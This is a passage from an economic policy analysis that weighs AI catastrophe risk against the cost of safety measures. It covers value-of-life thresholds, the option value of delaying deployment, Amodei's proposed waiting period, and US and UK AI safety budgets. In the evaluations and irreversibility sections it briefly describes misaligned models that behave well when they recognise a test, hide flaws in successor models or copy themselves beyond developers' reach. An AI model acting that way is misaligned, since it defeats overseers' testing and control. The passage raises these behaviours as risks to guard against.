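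The 0.28% depends on a value of life far above any that agencies use. Growiec and Prettner measure consumption in multiples of the level at which a person dies. Their results fit a starting consumption of about 47,000 times that level. The number looks like an ordinary yearly income in dollars, which would mean that a person can survive on one dollar a year. This makes life look enormously better than death and extra consumption look almost worthless.

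The next table shows how this affects the limit. The parameter θ measures how fast extra consumption loses value, like γ in Jones's earlier model. The last column uses a starting level adjusted to match HHS's value of $611,000 per year of life, which is about 11 times average consumption.

| θ | Largest acceptable risk in the paper | Implied value of a year of life, in years of consumption | Largest acceptable risk at HHS's value |
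|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 11 | 45% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 430 | 10% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 47,000 | 4.5% |

At their preferred θ of 1.5, the limit rises from 0.28% to about 10% when a year of life is given its usual value. A government that bases its analysis on the VSL should use the higher figure, which exceeds most estimates of the risk over the next decade. But it should not treat a risk below 10% as permission to go ahead, because the comparison, like Jones's 2024 model, leaves out the option of waiting.

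### The price of certain safety

Growiec and Prettner also calculate what people would pay to make AI perfectly safe. They use a θ of 1, which happens to imply a value of life close to the official one, so these results are more relevant to government analysis than the 0.28%. To avoid a 10% chance of immediate extinction, people would give up 87.5% of their consumption every year, forever. To avoid a 1% chance of immediate extinction and a further 1% chance after 50 years, they would give up 25% a year in the main case, and at least 10% for every growth rate and discount rate in the paper.

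These shares are so large partly because AI makes everyone rich. When consumption grows by 30% a year, giving up a quarter of it sets someone back only about a year, and giving up 87.5% sets them back about seven. Most people would accept a seven-year delay to avoid a one-in-ten chance that everyone dies. But a government has to pay for safety research before the takeover, out of today's much smaller income, and it cannot borrow against future income that may never exist.

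The 10% result applies only once a takeover is certain, so the paper's description of it as holding even for Yann LeCun's estimate of the danger is misleading. LeCun's estimate is below 0.01%, and Growiec and Prettner reproduce it by assuming that AI has only a 1-in-200 chance of both arriving and taking over. If people pay before they know whether a takeover will happen, the same model gives about 0.14% of consumption a year in the main case. For the United States, that is roughly $27 billion a year, which is still a large sum for a risk of one in 10,000.

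The most that people would pay to eliminate the risk also differs from the amount a government should spend, because real programmes remove only part of the risk. A partial cut can be worth far less. In the same model, lowering a 10% risk by 0.1 percentage points is worth about 2% of consumption a year, compared with 87.5% for eliminating it.

The optimal safety budget can be zero even when people would pay a lot to eliminate all the removable risk with certainty. At Jones's baseline, half of a 1% risk is removable, and people would pay about 0.6 of a year's income to eliminate that half, or roughly 6% of income a year for ten years. The available programme costs a full year's income and eliminates only half of the removable risk. That reduction is worth 0.3 of a year's income to them, so they should refuse the programme. Growiec and Prettner conclude that the world spends far too little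 on AI safety, but their model includes neither a safety programme nor an estimate of what extra spending would achieve.

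## Irreversible harm and the value of waiting for information

An ordinary cost-benefit test compares taking a step now with never taking it. Jones's 2024 model and Growiec and Prettner's 0.28% limit both rest on this comparison. But governments and developers can also wait for more information before deciding. Leaving out that option does little harm when a mistake is easy to correct, as when a city can close a new bus route after finding the buses empty. It matters when the step can't be undone and better information is on the way.

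### A release that passes the test but should wait

Suppose a developer has finished an AI system. Releasing it yields a benefit of 100 if it is safe and a loss of 3,000 if it is not, and there is a 2% chance that it is not. Releasing it now is worth

0.98 × 100 − 0.02 × 3,000 = 38

This is more than zero, so the release passes. But the developer could also wait a year, at a cost of 5 in delayed benefits, and run a test that shows for certain whether the system is dangerous. A dangerous system then never leaves the building, and waiting is worth

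0.98 × 100 − 5 = 93

Real tests miss things. If the test catches a share *s* of dangerous systems and never condemns a safe one, waiting is worth

98 − 60 × (1 − s) − 5 = 33 + 60s

This exceeds 38 when *s* is above 5/60, or about 8%.

| Share of dangerous systems caught | Value of waiting | Value of releasing now |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 33 | 38 |
| 8.3% | 38 | 38 |
| 25% | 48 | 38 |
| 50% | 63 | 38 |
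| 100% | 93 | 38 |

If the developer learns nothing, waiting loses 5 and brings no benefit. False alarms also reduce the value of waiting. A test that detects half of the dangerous systems is worth waiting for only if it wrongly flags fewer than about a quarter of the safe ones.

A test result is useful only if it can change the decision. Releasing the system is worthwhile as long as the chance of danger is below 100 ÷ 3,100, or 3.2%. A test whose strongest warning would raise the estimated chance from 2% to 3% therefore has no value here, because releasing the system would still be worthwhile.

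Ignoring the chance to learn can also make a developer too cautious. If the chance of danger were 5%, releasing now would be worth −55, so a developer using the ordinary test would never release the system, even though waiting for a perfect test would be worth 90.

### Quasi-option value and the value of information

Economists worked out this reasoning for irreversible projects such as building on wilderness. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), by Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and work by Claude Henry in the same year showed that a planner who expects to learn more about the land's value should be more reluctant to build on it now. The extra benefit of keeping the choice open is called quasi-option value, which the OECD describes as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

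Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, give a simple version with two periods, the present and the future. Writing *P* for the future benefit of land left wild and *D* for the future benefit of developed land, they define

quasi-option value = E[max(P, D)] − max(E[P], E[D])

where E means the expected value. In the first term, the planner learns the true benefits and then picks the better use. In the second, the planner has to choose on the averages. The first term is never smaller, because a planner who learns the truth can always ignore it. In the AI example, the terms are 98 and 38, so the quasi-option value is 60. The benefit of acting early is the 5 that waiting would cost, which is far too little to justify giving up 60.

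Fisher and Hanemann illustrate the formula with a perennial relative of corn that botanists found in the mountains of Jalisco, Mexico. Crossing it with ordinary corn might produce a cheaper crop, but only if its habitat is left undeveloped. In their partly invented figures, preserving the land has a 25% chance of bringing this benefit. The expected future benefit is $3.1 billion from development and $0.76 billion from preservation. The quasi-option value is still $328 million, so a planner should develop the land now only if doing so brings at least $328 million more in the present period than preserving it.

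The value of information differs slightly from the quasi-option value. It is the gain from deciding with the information instead of without it, assuming the best choice in each case. Without a test, the AI developer would release now and get 38. With a perfect test, the developer would wait and get 93, so the information is worth 55. The quasi-option value is 60 because it compares waiting with a test (93) to waiting without one (33).

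Hanemann's *Information and the concept of option value* (1989) shows that quasi-option value is distinct from the value of information. If waiting cost 70 instead of 5, the developer should release at once whether or not a test was coming. The information would be worth nothing, because it would arrive too late to change the decision, but the quasi-option value would still be 60. An analyst who reports only the 60 could make a worthless delay look attractive. Adding the 60 to the 93 would also be wrong, because the 93 already includes the value of what the test reveals.

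### Irreversible costs on the other side

The costs of preventing a disaster can be as permanent as the damage prevented. The OECD points out that money spent on equipment with only one purpose is hard to recover.

The value of information can be a reason to postpone protection. Suppose a government can spend 10 on equipment that works against only one danger. There is a 20% chance that the danger is real, in which case the equipment averts a loss of 60. Buying it now is worth 0.2 × 60 − 10 = 2. If scientists will know within a year whether the danger is real, the government can wait and buy only if it is, which is worth up to 0.2 × (60 − 10) = 10. It should buy now only if more than two-thirds of the expected loss would come during that year.

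Robert Pindyck, a co-author of *Averting Catastrophes*, reached the general result in his work on climate policy, where the sunk cost of cutting emissions is a reason to wait and irreversible damage is a reason to act early. Which reason is stronger depends on the size of the cost and the damage, and on how quickly people will learn.

Some of the benefits lost by delaying AI are also irreversible, since a new drug can't help a patient who died before it arrived. In the release example, waiting is a mistake if it costs more than 60, even with a perfect test. By contrast, many safety measures are easy to stop. A government can end a research grant after a year and lose only what it has spent. A specialised laboratory is harder to abandon, and a law that creates a new regulator may last for decades.

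### What only deployment can reveal

Fisher and Hanemann assume that learning does not depend on development. This is reasonable for the Mexican corn, because botanists study a wild plant by collecting and breeding it, and bulldozing its habitat would teach them nothing. The assumption is less reasonable for AI. Developers can test in advance whether a model helps with a dangerous virus, but some failures appear only when millions of people use a system or when many copies of it interact, so tests before release cannot catch them.

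A small release could provide the missing information. Suppose the developer first gives the system to 1% of users, and that this trial reveals any danger and costs the same 5 in delay. If harm is proportional to the number of users, a dangerous system causes a loss of 30 instead of 3,000, and the trial is worth 92.4, almost as much as a perfect laboratory test. If a dangerous system would escape and cause the full loss however few people used it, the trial is worth only 33. Limited release is therefore much better for finding faults in medical advice or financial software than for finding out whether a system would take over.

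### Acemoglu and Lensman's case for gradual adoption

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) extends this reasoning to a whole economy over many years. In the model, every industry starts with an old technology that improves by 2% a year, and each can switch to a new one that improves faster. There is a 20% chance that the new technology is harmful. If it is, a disaster reveals this at a random date, after 20 years on average. From then on, the industries that use the technology suffer yearly damage of one to five times their output, and half of them cannot switch back.

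An industry should switch when

gain this year > chance of a disaster this year × chance of being stuck × loss from being stuck

At the start, the chance of a disaster is 20% × 5%, or 1% a year. Each year without a disaster makes it less likely that the technology is harmful. Industries where a disaster would do the least damage should switch first, and the others should follow as confidence grows. Acemoglu and Lensman find that full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6% a year and almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8%. The table applies their formula to the years between.

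| Years without a disaster | Chance that the technology is harmful | Industries using it, 2.6% growth | Industries using it, 3.8% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 20 | 8.4% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5.3% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3.3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2.0% | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 1.2% | 100% | 100% |

Surprisingly, a faster-improving technology should spread more slowly. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that damage grows with a technology's power, so one that improves faster does more harm if it goes wrong. Most of its benefits also lie far in the future, so delaying it by a few years loses only a small part of them.

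This second reason depends heavily on the discount rate. The calculation uses 4%, barely above the 3.8% growth rate, which gives enormous weight to the distant future. At the 7% rate in American guidance, the same formula gives full adoption after about 28 years for the slower technology and 20 years for the faster one, so the surprising result disappears. The result also reverses if the damage is smaller than the output that the new technology produces. If every industry could always switch back, none would have a reason to wait once the new technology was better.

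The assumption about learning matters even more. In the model, society learns at the same speed whether every industry uses the technology or none does. At 2.6% growth, no industry should adopt it for the first 18 years, yet the estimated chance of harm falls by more than half in that time. Acemoglu and Lensman defend this by saying that people can recognise many misuses without widespread adoption, and they leave experiments with early use to later research. If a disaster can happen only where people use the technology, they would learn nothing from 18 years without using it, and it would be better to start with small trials.

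The model fits disinformation and cyberattacks better than extinction, which would leave no industries to switch back. Years without a disaster are also reassuring only if the danger was already present. Ten harmless years with today's systems would be weak evidence about the safety of a far more capable system built in the eleventh.

Private firms in the model adopt the technology too early, because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman would set a tax on its use in each industry equal to the expected harm that firms ignore. If the government can't set a separate tax for each industry, it can let the low-damage industries choose freely and keep the most dangerous ones from using the technology until a set date.

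### The 60 to 90 day wait

In September 2026 Amodei called for slower progress in AI capabilities, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), so that "risk prevention has time to keep up". His November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), outlines a law that would, among other things, make leading developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve the capabilities of future ones. A government agency could lengthen the wait. He wants to prevent a loop in which each model builds the next without people understanding what is happening. Anthropic itself has adopted only a 14-day wait, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself* (2026).

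The proposal restricts one use of a model rather than its release, so the delay is not simply 60 or 90 days. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates that a 60-day wait after each new model would postpone superintelligence by about four months in total, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delay is limited because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. These estimates use a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a research group. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reports similar figures from the group itself, so the two sets of estimates are not independent.

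If a four-month delay held back all the benefits in the middle row of the 90-day example, it would cost about $500 billion. On Shulman and Thornley's cautious inputs, the delay would have to lower the probability of catastrophe by 0.08 percentage points to justify that cost. That is about 8% of Ord's estimated risk for the decade, which is coincidentally almost the same share as in the two-period example. The sceptics should reject the delay at that cost, as they would the 90-day delay.

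The value of waiting depends more on what people learn than on how long they wait. The system in the earlier example has a 2% chance of causing a loss of 3,000. If each month of waiting costs 5 and a month of testing catches a quarter of the dangerous faults that remain, the first month is worth 15, the fourth 6.3 and the fifth 4.7, so the best wait is four months. If a month of testing catches a tenth of them, the best wait is two months, and if it catches a twentieth, the developer should not wait at all. Nobody has measured how quickly testing catches the faults that could lead to a catastrophe.

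Amodei's proposal would be stronger if the law specified what developers must do with the time. In the forum post *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) suggests that developers file a digital fingerprint of each new version with an auditor and, for a fixed number of days, use that version only for safety testing. The period would start at ten days and might rise to 90, because some problems of more capable models take longer to appear, such as those that arise when many copies work together. Developers could keep training the model in the meantime, because annawang argues that blocking training too would encourage them to submit fewer versions for testing.

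Anthropic recently postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, which gives a little evidence about what a company can do with extra time. Amodei said the delay helped the company move staff to security and fix more than 18,000 security issues. Lifland's group estimates that the postponement pushes back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research continues. On that estimate, the delay sacrificed little progress. But the count of issues does not show how many were serious, and the company could have reassigned the staff without postponing the training.

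For the theory to apply, the step must also be hard to undo. Letting a new model help with research is usually reversible, because the company can delete a bad model and return to an earlier one. It becomes irreversible if the model hides a flaw in its successor and nobody notices, or if it copies itself somewhere the company cannot reach. Publishing a model's weights is more clearly irreversible, since other people will keep their copies. A government that could require only one waiting period might do better to require it before publication.

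Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait hopelessly short. He assumes that six more generations of models separate the start of rapid self-improvement from dangerous capabilities, so the waits would total only 84 days. Lifland welcomes the waiting period but wants a longer one, and favours pausing AI research while the United States negotiates a slowdown with China. Amodei calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable". Much of this disagreement is about how fast people can learn. Lifland thinks that making superintelligence safe will take many years. If he is right, a wait of a few months would end long before the important information arrives.

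They also disagree about how rivals affect the value of waiting. Waiting keeps open the option of preventing harm only if no competitor releases a similar system first. In the two-period example, a test that catches a quarter of dangerous systems is worth 15, and waiting for it costs 5. If a competitor is more than two-thirds likely to release an equally dangerous system in the meantime, the test is worth less than the cost of waiting. A law that binds every leading developer is therefore worth more than one company's promise to wait, and an agreement that includes China would be worth more still.

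### Paying for better tests

Spending on evaluations, which test what AI systems can do and how they behave, increases the share of dangerous systems caught during a wait. If someone acts on every warning, a $10 billion evaluation programme has to remove about 1/650 of a 1% risk to break even on the cautious inputs, the same as any other AI programme of that size. If developers ignore half of the warnings, it has to catch twice as much of the danger. Evaluations have no value for this purpose if nobody is able and willing to stop a system that fails.

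These thresholds are low, but the most dangerous systems may be the hardest to catch. A misaligned system has reason to behave well when it recognises a test, so an evaluation could find many ordinary faults and still miss the misalignment. A false pass could even do harm by leading a developer to release a system it would otherwise have held back. Research on whether evaluations detect deliberately hidden faults may therefore be worth more than running existing evaluations more often.

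Learning how well the tests work also has value. Before deciding whether to require a wait of 14 days or 90, a government could spend $100 million planting known faults in models and checking how many the evaluators find. It could not recover the money if the tests proved useless, but knowing that would spare the country a much more expensive delay.

### Cochrane's objections to acting now

John Cochrane, an economist at the Hoover Institution, argues for the opposite kind of waiting, in which governments hold off until they see a problem. In a Cato podcast, he criticised a public letter in which hundreds of economists, AI researchers and technology executives said that policymakers must act now to steer AI. He found it absurd to admit that nobody understands what AI will do and then demand that government steer it. In his view, people can respond to problems "in real time if and when they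 occur", as they did with the dangers of early aircraft.

Cochrane was talking mainly about jobs, and there his argument fits the theory well. If AI puts people out of work, a government can still extend unemployment benefits or pay for retraining next year, when it knows who needs help, so it gains little by committing early. He did not discuss extinction in the podcast, although he ranked "unknown unknowns" above job losses as a danger. His comparison with aircraft fails for a catastrophe that kills most people, because engineers made flying safer by studying crashes that each killed a small number of people and left everyone else able to learn from them.

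He also asked which market failure the signatories wanted to correct. The answer is unclear for unemployment but fairly simple for catastrophe, because a developer that puts everyone's life at risk bears only a small part of the loss and could never compensate the victims. The same failure leads firms to adopt the technology too early in Acemoglu and Lensman's model.

Cochrane's examples of excessive caution are harder to answer. He said that vague fears held back nuclear power for a generation, which worsened climate change, and that Europe lost a generation of benefits from genetically modified crops. These harms from prevention were irreversible and lasted long after better information was available. Cochrane expects a regulator that approves AI models in advance to censor what they say and to protect large companies from competitors. He added that the United States can slow its own developers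 but not China's. An analyst should therefore include the chance that a "temporary" waiting period becomes permanent, as well as the chance that it prevents a disaster.

A government can avoid part of this conflict by preparing to act without yet imposing a rule. *Radical Optionality*, an essay on AI policy, warns that acting too early can lock in bad rules and that acting too late can leave no chance to govern AI, and it recommends building the government's capacity now. Hiring people who can test models and securing access to developers' systems costs little compared with a delay, and a later government can reverse both. Cochrane would probably still object to some of this, since he doubts that more research on what nobody can know is worth the money. His objection is fair when applied to long-range forecasts of the labour market, but much weaker when applied to tests of a system that already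 exists.

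## What governments spend on AI safety compared with what the analysis supports

The United States spends about $10 million a year, or three cents per American, on its main government office for testing AI systems. Shulman and Thornley's AI programme would cost up to $1 billion a year, a hundred times as much, and Jones's figure of 1% of GDP is about $310 billion. Britain spends eight times as much as the United States on its testing institute, which is still far less than either estimate.

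### American budgets

The American office is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Commerce Department. The Biden administration set it up as the AI Safety Institute. It later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and recently took a third name that includes the words "Super Intelligence". ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026) reports that the office has no permanent head and has stopped publishing its research. One director lasted only days in April, and his successor resigned after a few months.

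Congress gave NIST $55 million for AI research and measurement in the 2026 fiscal year, including $10 million for CAISI, according to *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026). The letter urged the House's budget-writers to fund this work in full. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) puts CAISI's current budget at $11 million and describes a request to raise it to $28 million in 2027. The same request would cut laboratory programmes at NIST, CAISI's parent agency, from $844 million to $729 million.

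A bill in the House of Representatives would write CAISI into law and authorise $20 million a year for it from 2027 to 2032, though Congress would still have to appropriate the money separately. The House science committee approved the bill unanimously in June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called the $20 million "insufficient" and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million, but withdrew it because nobody could yet say how much CAISI needs. The committee's chairman also wanted more than $20 million.

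Counting the whole $10 million as spending against catastrophe is generous, because only part of CAISI's work concerns catastrophe. NIST (2026) lists five aims for it: spreading AI through the American economy, encouraging other countries to adopt American AI, tracking competition with China, helping people deploy AI securely, and protecting American AI from adversaries. The work closest to preventing catastrophe is its testing of commercial systems for cyber, chemical and biological threats. The 2027 request would expand this testing, but is also meant to advance "America's technological and marketplace dominance".

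Research grants add a little, such as the $20 million that Shulman and Thornley mention the National Science Foundation awarding for AI safety research in 2023. The federal government has pledged far more, $5 billion, to boost the use of AI in government-backed scientific research (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). That amount would fund CAISI at its present size for 500 years.

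### British budgets

Britain's science and technology department planned to spend £66 million on the AI Security Institute in 2025/26 and £60 million a year from then until 2029/30, to maintain its current operations (DSIT, 2025). The institute tests the most powerful models before their release. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* converts £120 million to $161 million. At that rate, £60 million is about $80 million, or $1.20 for each person in Britain, which is 40 times what the United States spends per head on CAISI.

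The October 2026 budget included another £120 million for the institute, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026). If that money covers the three years to 2029/30, the institute's budget will rise from £60 million to £100 million a year. The Treasury also promised £165 million for biosecurity, including £100 million for a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats. Koopman's *Budget 2026* (2026) reported a further £40 million for a unit that will detect and respond to AI systems operating outside their intended controls, and £154 million for several cyber defence projects.

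The unit for uncontrolled AI systems and the extra money for the institute are the most relevant to an AI catastrophe, and together come to £160 million, or about $215 million. The biosecurity money raises the total to £325 million. Much of the biosecurity money would be useful even if AI posed no danger, because the government will spend some of it on monitoring ordinary diseases and developing treatments for them. The cyber defence projects mainly protect hospitals, infrastructure and businesses from attacks that would kill few people.

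Public research money is harder to classify. UKRI, which funds most British public research, has committed £1.6 billion to AI over four years. Some of its priorities might help with safety, such as AI that can explain its answers and systems that keep a person involved in decisions. Others, such as running AI on small devices and reducing AI's environmental impact, have little to do with catastrophe.

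| Programme | Budget | Connection to catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI | $10 million a year | Tests for cyber, chemical and biological threats, alongside the promotion of American AI |
| Other AI work at NIST | $45 million a year | Mostly measurement and standards |
| National Science Foundation grants | $20 million in total | Research on AI safety |
| UK AI Security Institute | £60 million a year, plus £120 million in total | Tests of the most powerful models |
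| UK unit for uncontrolled AI systems | £40 million in total | Detecting and responding to loss of control |
| UK biosecurity initiative | £165 million in total | Engineered pathogens, but also ordinary diseases |
| UK cyber defence | £154 million in total | Mostly smaller attacks |

### Other countries, companies and charities

Canada gave its AI safety institute C$50 million over five years, or about US$7 million a year, when it opened in 2024. The European Union's AI Office enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models and also promotes European AI, so its running costs are a poor measure of what the EU spends on preventing catastrophe. Japan's institute sits inside a state agency that promotes information technology, so its cost is hard to separate from the agency's.

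Company and charitable spending is even less certain. The forum post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (Impatient_Longtermist, 2025; 3 OOMs is a factor of 1,000) puts global AI safety spending in 2024 at just over $100 million but gives no source. That figure looks too low if it includes governments and companies, because the British institute alone had about $89 million for 2025/26.

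Companies could easily outspend governments on safety research. In Gan's model, a developer devotes 5% of its computing power to it. If the developer paid $10 billion a year for computing, that share would cost $500 million, or 50 times CAISI's budget. This research may not all lower the risk of catastrophe, since some of it mainly improves the product.

Some company support goes directly to governments. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised the British biosecurity laboratory up to £200 million in credits to use their models, more than the government is spending on the whole biosecurity initiative. The credits are worth their full price to the laboratory only if it would have bought that much access anyway, and they probably cost the companies less than £200 million to provide.

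### What current American spending has to achieve

At $10 million a year, CAISI costs $100 million over a decade. With Shulman and Thornley's cautious inputs, the benefits equal that cost if the spending lowers the probability of a global catastrophe by 1 in 6.5 million. The table compares this threshold with those for larger budgets. The $75 million row adds the rest of NIST's AI work and assumes, generously, that the National Science Foundation awards $20 million in safety grants every year.

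| Yearly budget | Cost over ten years | Fall in probability needed | Share of a 1% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million (CAISI now) | $100 million | 1 in 6.5 million | 1 in 65,000 |
| $28 million (2027 request) | $280 million | 1 in 2.3 million | 1 in 23,000 |
| $75 million (broad US total) | $750 million | 1 in 860,000 | 1 in 8,600 |
| $100 million (Obernolte's amendment) | $1 billion | 1 in 650,000 | 1 in 6,500 |

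The calculation can also run the other way. If an analyst assumes how far CAISI lowers the risk, its budget gives the value per American life at which the spending breaks even:

value per life = cost × 1.07¹⁰ ÷ American lives saved

If CAISI removes a thousandth of the 1% risk that Ord's estimate gives for the decade, the probability of catastrophe falls by 0.001 percentage points. That saves about 1,830 American lives in expectation, and the implied value is $107,000 per life. If CAISI removes only one part in 100,000 of that risk, it saves about 18 lives in expectation, and the implied value is $10.7 million per life.

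Under the first assumption, the government stops spending when saving a life costs more than about 1/130 of the Department of Transportation's $14.2 million. Under the second, it pays more than the $7 million in the cautious calculation but somewhat less than the department would. Nobody can measure CAISI's effect well enough to choose between these assumptions, so we can't tell from the budget alone how much the government values protection from AI.

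Britain's institute must reduce risk by much more than CAISI to break even for the country that funds it. At £60 million a year for a decade, and with each death valued at £2 million, it must lower the probability of a global catastrophe by about 1 in 125,000. CAISI's threshold on the same basis, without discounting, is 1 in 13 million. The British threshold is about 100 times higher because Britain spends eight times as much, has a fifth as many people to protect and uses a lower VSL. A cut of 1 in 125,000 would still remove only 1/1,250 of a 1% risk.

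### Chevalier's asteroid test

Chevalier used asteroids to test whether Americans pay as much to prevent extinction as the VSL suggests they should. Like a misaligned AI, a large asteroid could kill everyone, and no country could stop one without protecting the others too. But the technology for stopping asteroids is better understood. In 2022, NASA's DART mission hit an asteroid that was large enough to destroy a city but posed no threat to Earth, and changed its path.

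She first estimated the yearly chance that an asteroid devastates the United States. An impact that might end civilisation has a probability of about 1 in 700,000 a year. A smaller one that could destroy a city has a probability of about 1 in 20,000, and the United States covers 2% of the Earth's surface:

1/700,000 + 0.02 × 1/20,000 = about 2.4 in a million a year

Chevalier guessed that NASA's work since 2015 had permanently halved this risk. Over ten years, that is a cut of 1.2 in 100,000. She put the cost at $3 billion, a deliberately high figure, since the country had spent less than $2 billion from 2015 to 2024 and was spending about $300 million a year by 2025. With 340 million Americans, the implied value per life is

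$3 billion ÷ (0.000012 × 340 million) = about $0.75 million

This is a tenth of the $7.5 million benchmark she took from Jones. She concluded that spending on this existential risk is far below what standard values would justify.

Chevalier named three things that could raise her estimate of $0.75 million per life. Her calculation assumes that each extra dollar reduces the risk as much as the last. If returns diminish, the last dollars saved fewer lives than the average dollar, so the government was paying more for each of those lives. DART may also have worked better than officials expected when they funded it. If they had expected it to remove only a quarter of the risk, they were willing to pay $1.5 million per life. Finally, the cost of continued monitoring might belong in the total.

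A larger correction is needed for smaller asteroids, because Chevalier counts a strike by one anywhere in the United States as killing all 340 million Americans. Such a strike would destroy one city at most, apart from wider effects on the climate. If each such strike is counted as a million deaths instead, almost all the benefit comes from reducing the risk of a civilisation-ending impact. The programme then saves about 2,400 lives over ten years, and the implied value of a life rises to $1.2 million. If an impact of that size killed half of all Americans instead of everyone, the value would be $2.5 million.

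Her guess that NASA has halved the risk is also doubtful for the largest asteroids. An asteroid ten times as wide as DART's target has about 1,000 times the mass, so DART's success does not show that anyone could deflect it. On the other hand, she counts only ten years of benefit from a permanent improvement. If the benefit lasts 30 years and upkeep after the first decade costs $100 million a year, the $1.2 million falls to $0.7 million.

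The test therefore suggests that the United States spends less on this protection than the VSL would support, but the factor of ten is not robust. A low cost per life may also mean only that the government found a cheap measure. If a town can install one crossing light for $100,000 per life saved and has no use for another, its small budget does not prove that it places a low value on life. The test shows underspending only if more money would have bought further protection at a similar price, as Chevalier's assumption of constant returns implies.

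Other countries spend even less. Europe's Hera mission, which will examine the asteroid that DART hit, cost about $398 million over several years. Chevalier's generous estimate of European spending is $193 million a year, about half the American amount per person. European VSLs are also about half the American level, so Europe falls short of its benchmark by a similar proportion to the United States. The rest of the world spends almost nothing. If American and European efforts have together halved the chance of a civilisation-ending impact, and such an impact would kill everyone, the world is paying about $84,000 per life saved, or about a twentieth of the world-average VSL of $1.6 million.

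### What the public would pay

Chevalier cites a 2023 Pew Research Center survey in which 60% of American adults put asteroid protection at the top of NASA's priorities and 9% thought NASA should not do it. The survey did not tell respondents how much the work would cost. NASA spends $300 million a year on it, about 90 cents per American, and many of the same people might support it at $10 each but oppose it at $100.

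This support does not transfer directly to AI. Astronomers can track an asteroid and revise the danger as they learn more. The estimated chance that 2024 YR4, an asteroid large enough to destroy a city, would hit the Earth peaked at 3% in February 2025, and further observations then ruled out the threat. Nobody can observe a future AI system, so voters have no similar way to judge whether the government is spending enough.

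Polls about AI mostly ask whether people are worried or want stricter rules, not how much they would pay to reduce the risk. A more useful survey would ask how much extra tax people would pay each year for a decade to lower their chance of dying in an AI catastrophe from 10 in 1,000 to 9 in 1,000. At a VSL of $10 million, the answer should be about $1,000 a year. Researchers should also ask some respondents about a reduction one-tenth as large, to check that the answers change with the size of the reduction.

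Even a low answer could justify large budgets. Suppose the average adult would pay $50 a year for that cut, which implies a VSL of only $500,000. About 260 million American adults would together pay $13 billion a year, or 1,300 times CAISI's budget. But this would justify spending that much only on a programme that delivered the whole cut of one in 1,000, and nobody has shown that such a programme exists.

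### Why the budgets are so small

Some officials may doubt that the risk is serious, which is a good reason to refuse a $10 billion programme but a weaker one for keeping CAISI so small. If CAISI removes a thousandth of the risk, its $100 million cost passes a cost-benefit test on the cautious inputs as long as the risk over the decade is at least about 0.015%, which is almost the same as the sceptics' estimate. An official who objects to the present budget must therefore think that the risk is lower than the sceptics estimate or that testing achieves very little.

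Each country also has a reason to let others pay for prevention. Chevalier expects this to be a greater problem for AI than for asteroids, because AI brings large and immediate profits. If the United States slowed its own developers, poorer countries that need the growth more might take extra risks and offset some of the benefit.

Free-riding cannot be the whole explanation, though. A large, rich country gains most from its own spending, so it should be the least willing to leave the problem to others. The United States does spend more on asteroids than Europe and far more than anyone else, but Britain spends more than the United States on testing AI models, which mostly come from American companies. The United States may be free-riding on Britain, but because it has much more to lose, it should be spending more than Britain.

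Politics also explains part of the gap. If a safety programme prevents a disaster, voters may not know there was anything to prevent, so they don't know to credit anyone. A law's sponsors, however, can get credit for passing it before it is funded. In 2005 Congress ordered NASA to find at least 90% of asteroids 140 metres or wider by 2020, then left the search largely unfunded for years. The same could happen with the CAISI bill, which authorises money without providing any.

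Politicians respond more readily to visible trouble. Britain announced its extra money after security incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic models during testing had put pressure on governments to act. A budget based on expected losses would have risen earlier, as evidence of the danger accumulated, and would depend less on recent news. Chevalier noted in 2025 that Congress and the president had kept funding asteroid defence while cutting spending on AI risk.

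A shortage of good projects and experienced staff limits very large budgets. Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* describes a £5 million British programme that gives up to £200,000 to each project. Spending $1 billion a year would require about 3,700 grants of that size, and reviewers would struggle to find that many projects worth funding. Jones's $310 billion would require more than a million. But $10 million would fund only 37, and the British institute already runs on eight times that amount. A shortage of talent therefore does not explain why CAISI's budget is so low.

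Another explanation is that governments expect AI companies to pay. In September 2026 President Trump asked the leading companies to undertake "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact, without saying how his administration would check that they did. This is fair in principle, since the companies create the danger and expect to profit from it. But they would spend too little if left alone, because they would bear only a small part of the loss from a catastrophe.

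Cost-benefit analysis also mostly separates who pays from whether the work is worth doing. A $10 million test that lowers the risk enough to justify its cost is worth running whether taxpayers or OpenAI pay for it. Charging companies has a small advantage, since it avoids the 25 cents of economic loss that OMB adds to each dollar of tax. American drug companies already pay fees that fund much of the government's review of new medicines. But an office that depends on such fees might become reluctant to fail the products of the companies that pay them. Public money does not guarantee independence either. Former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's staff had to report informally to the White House, and critics fear that this could lead the office to soften its findings.

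### Judging the next dollar

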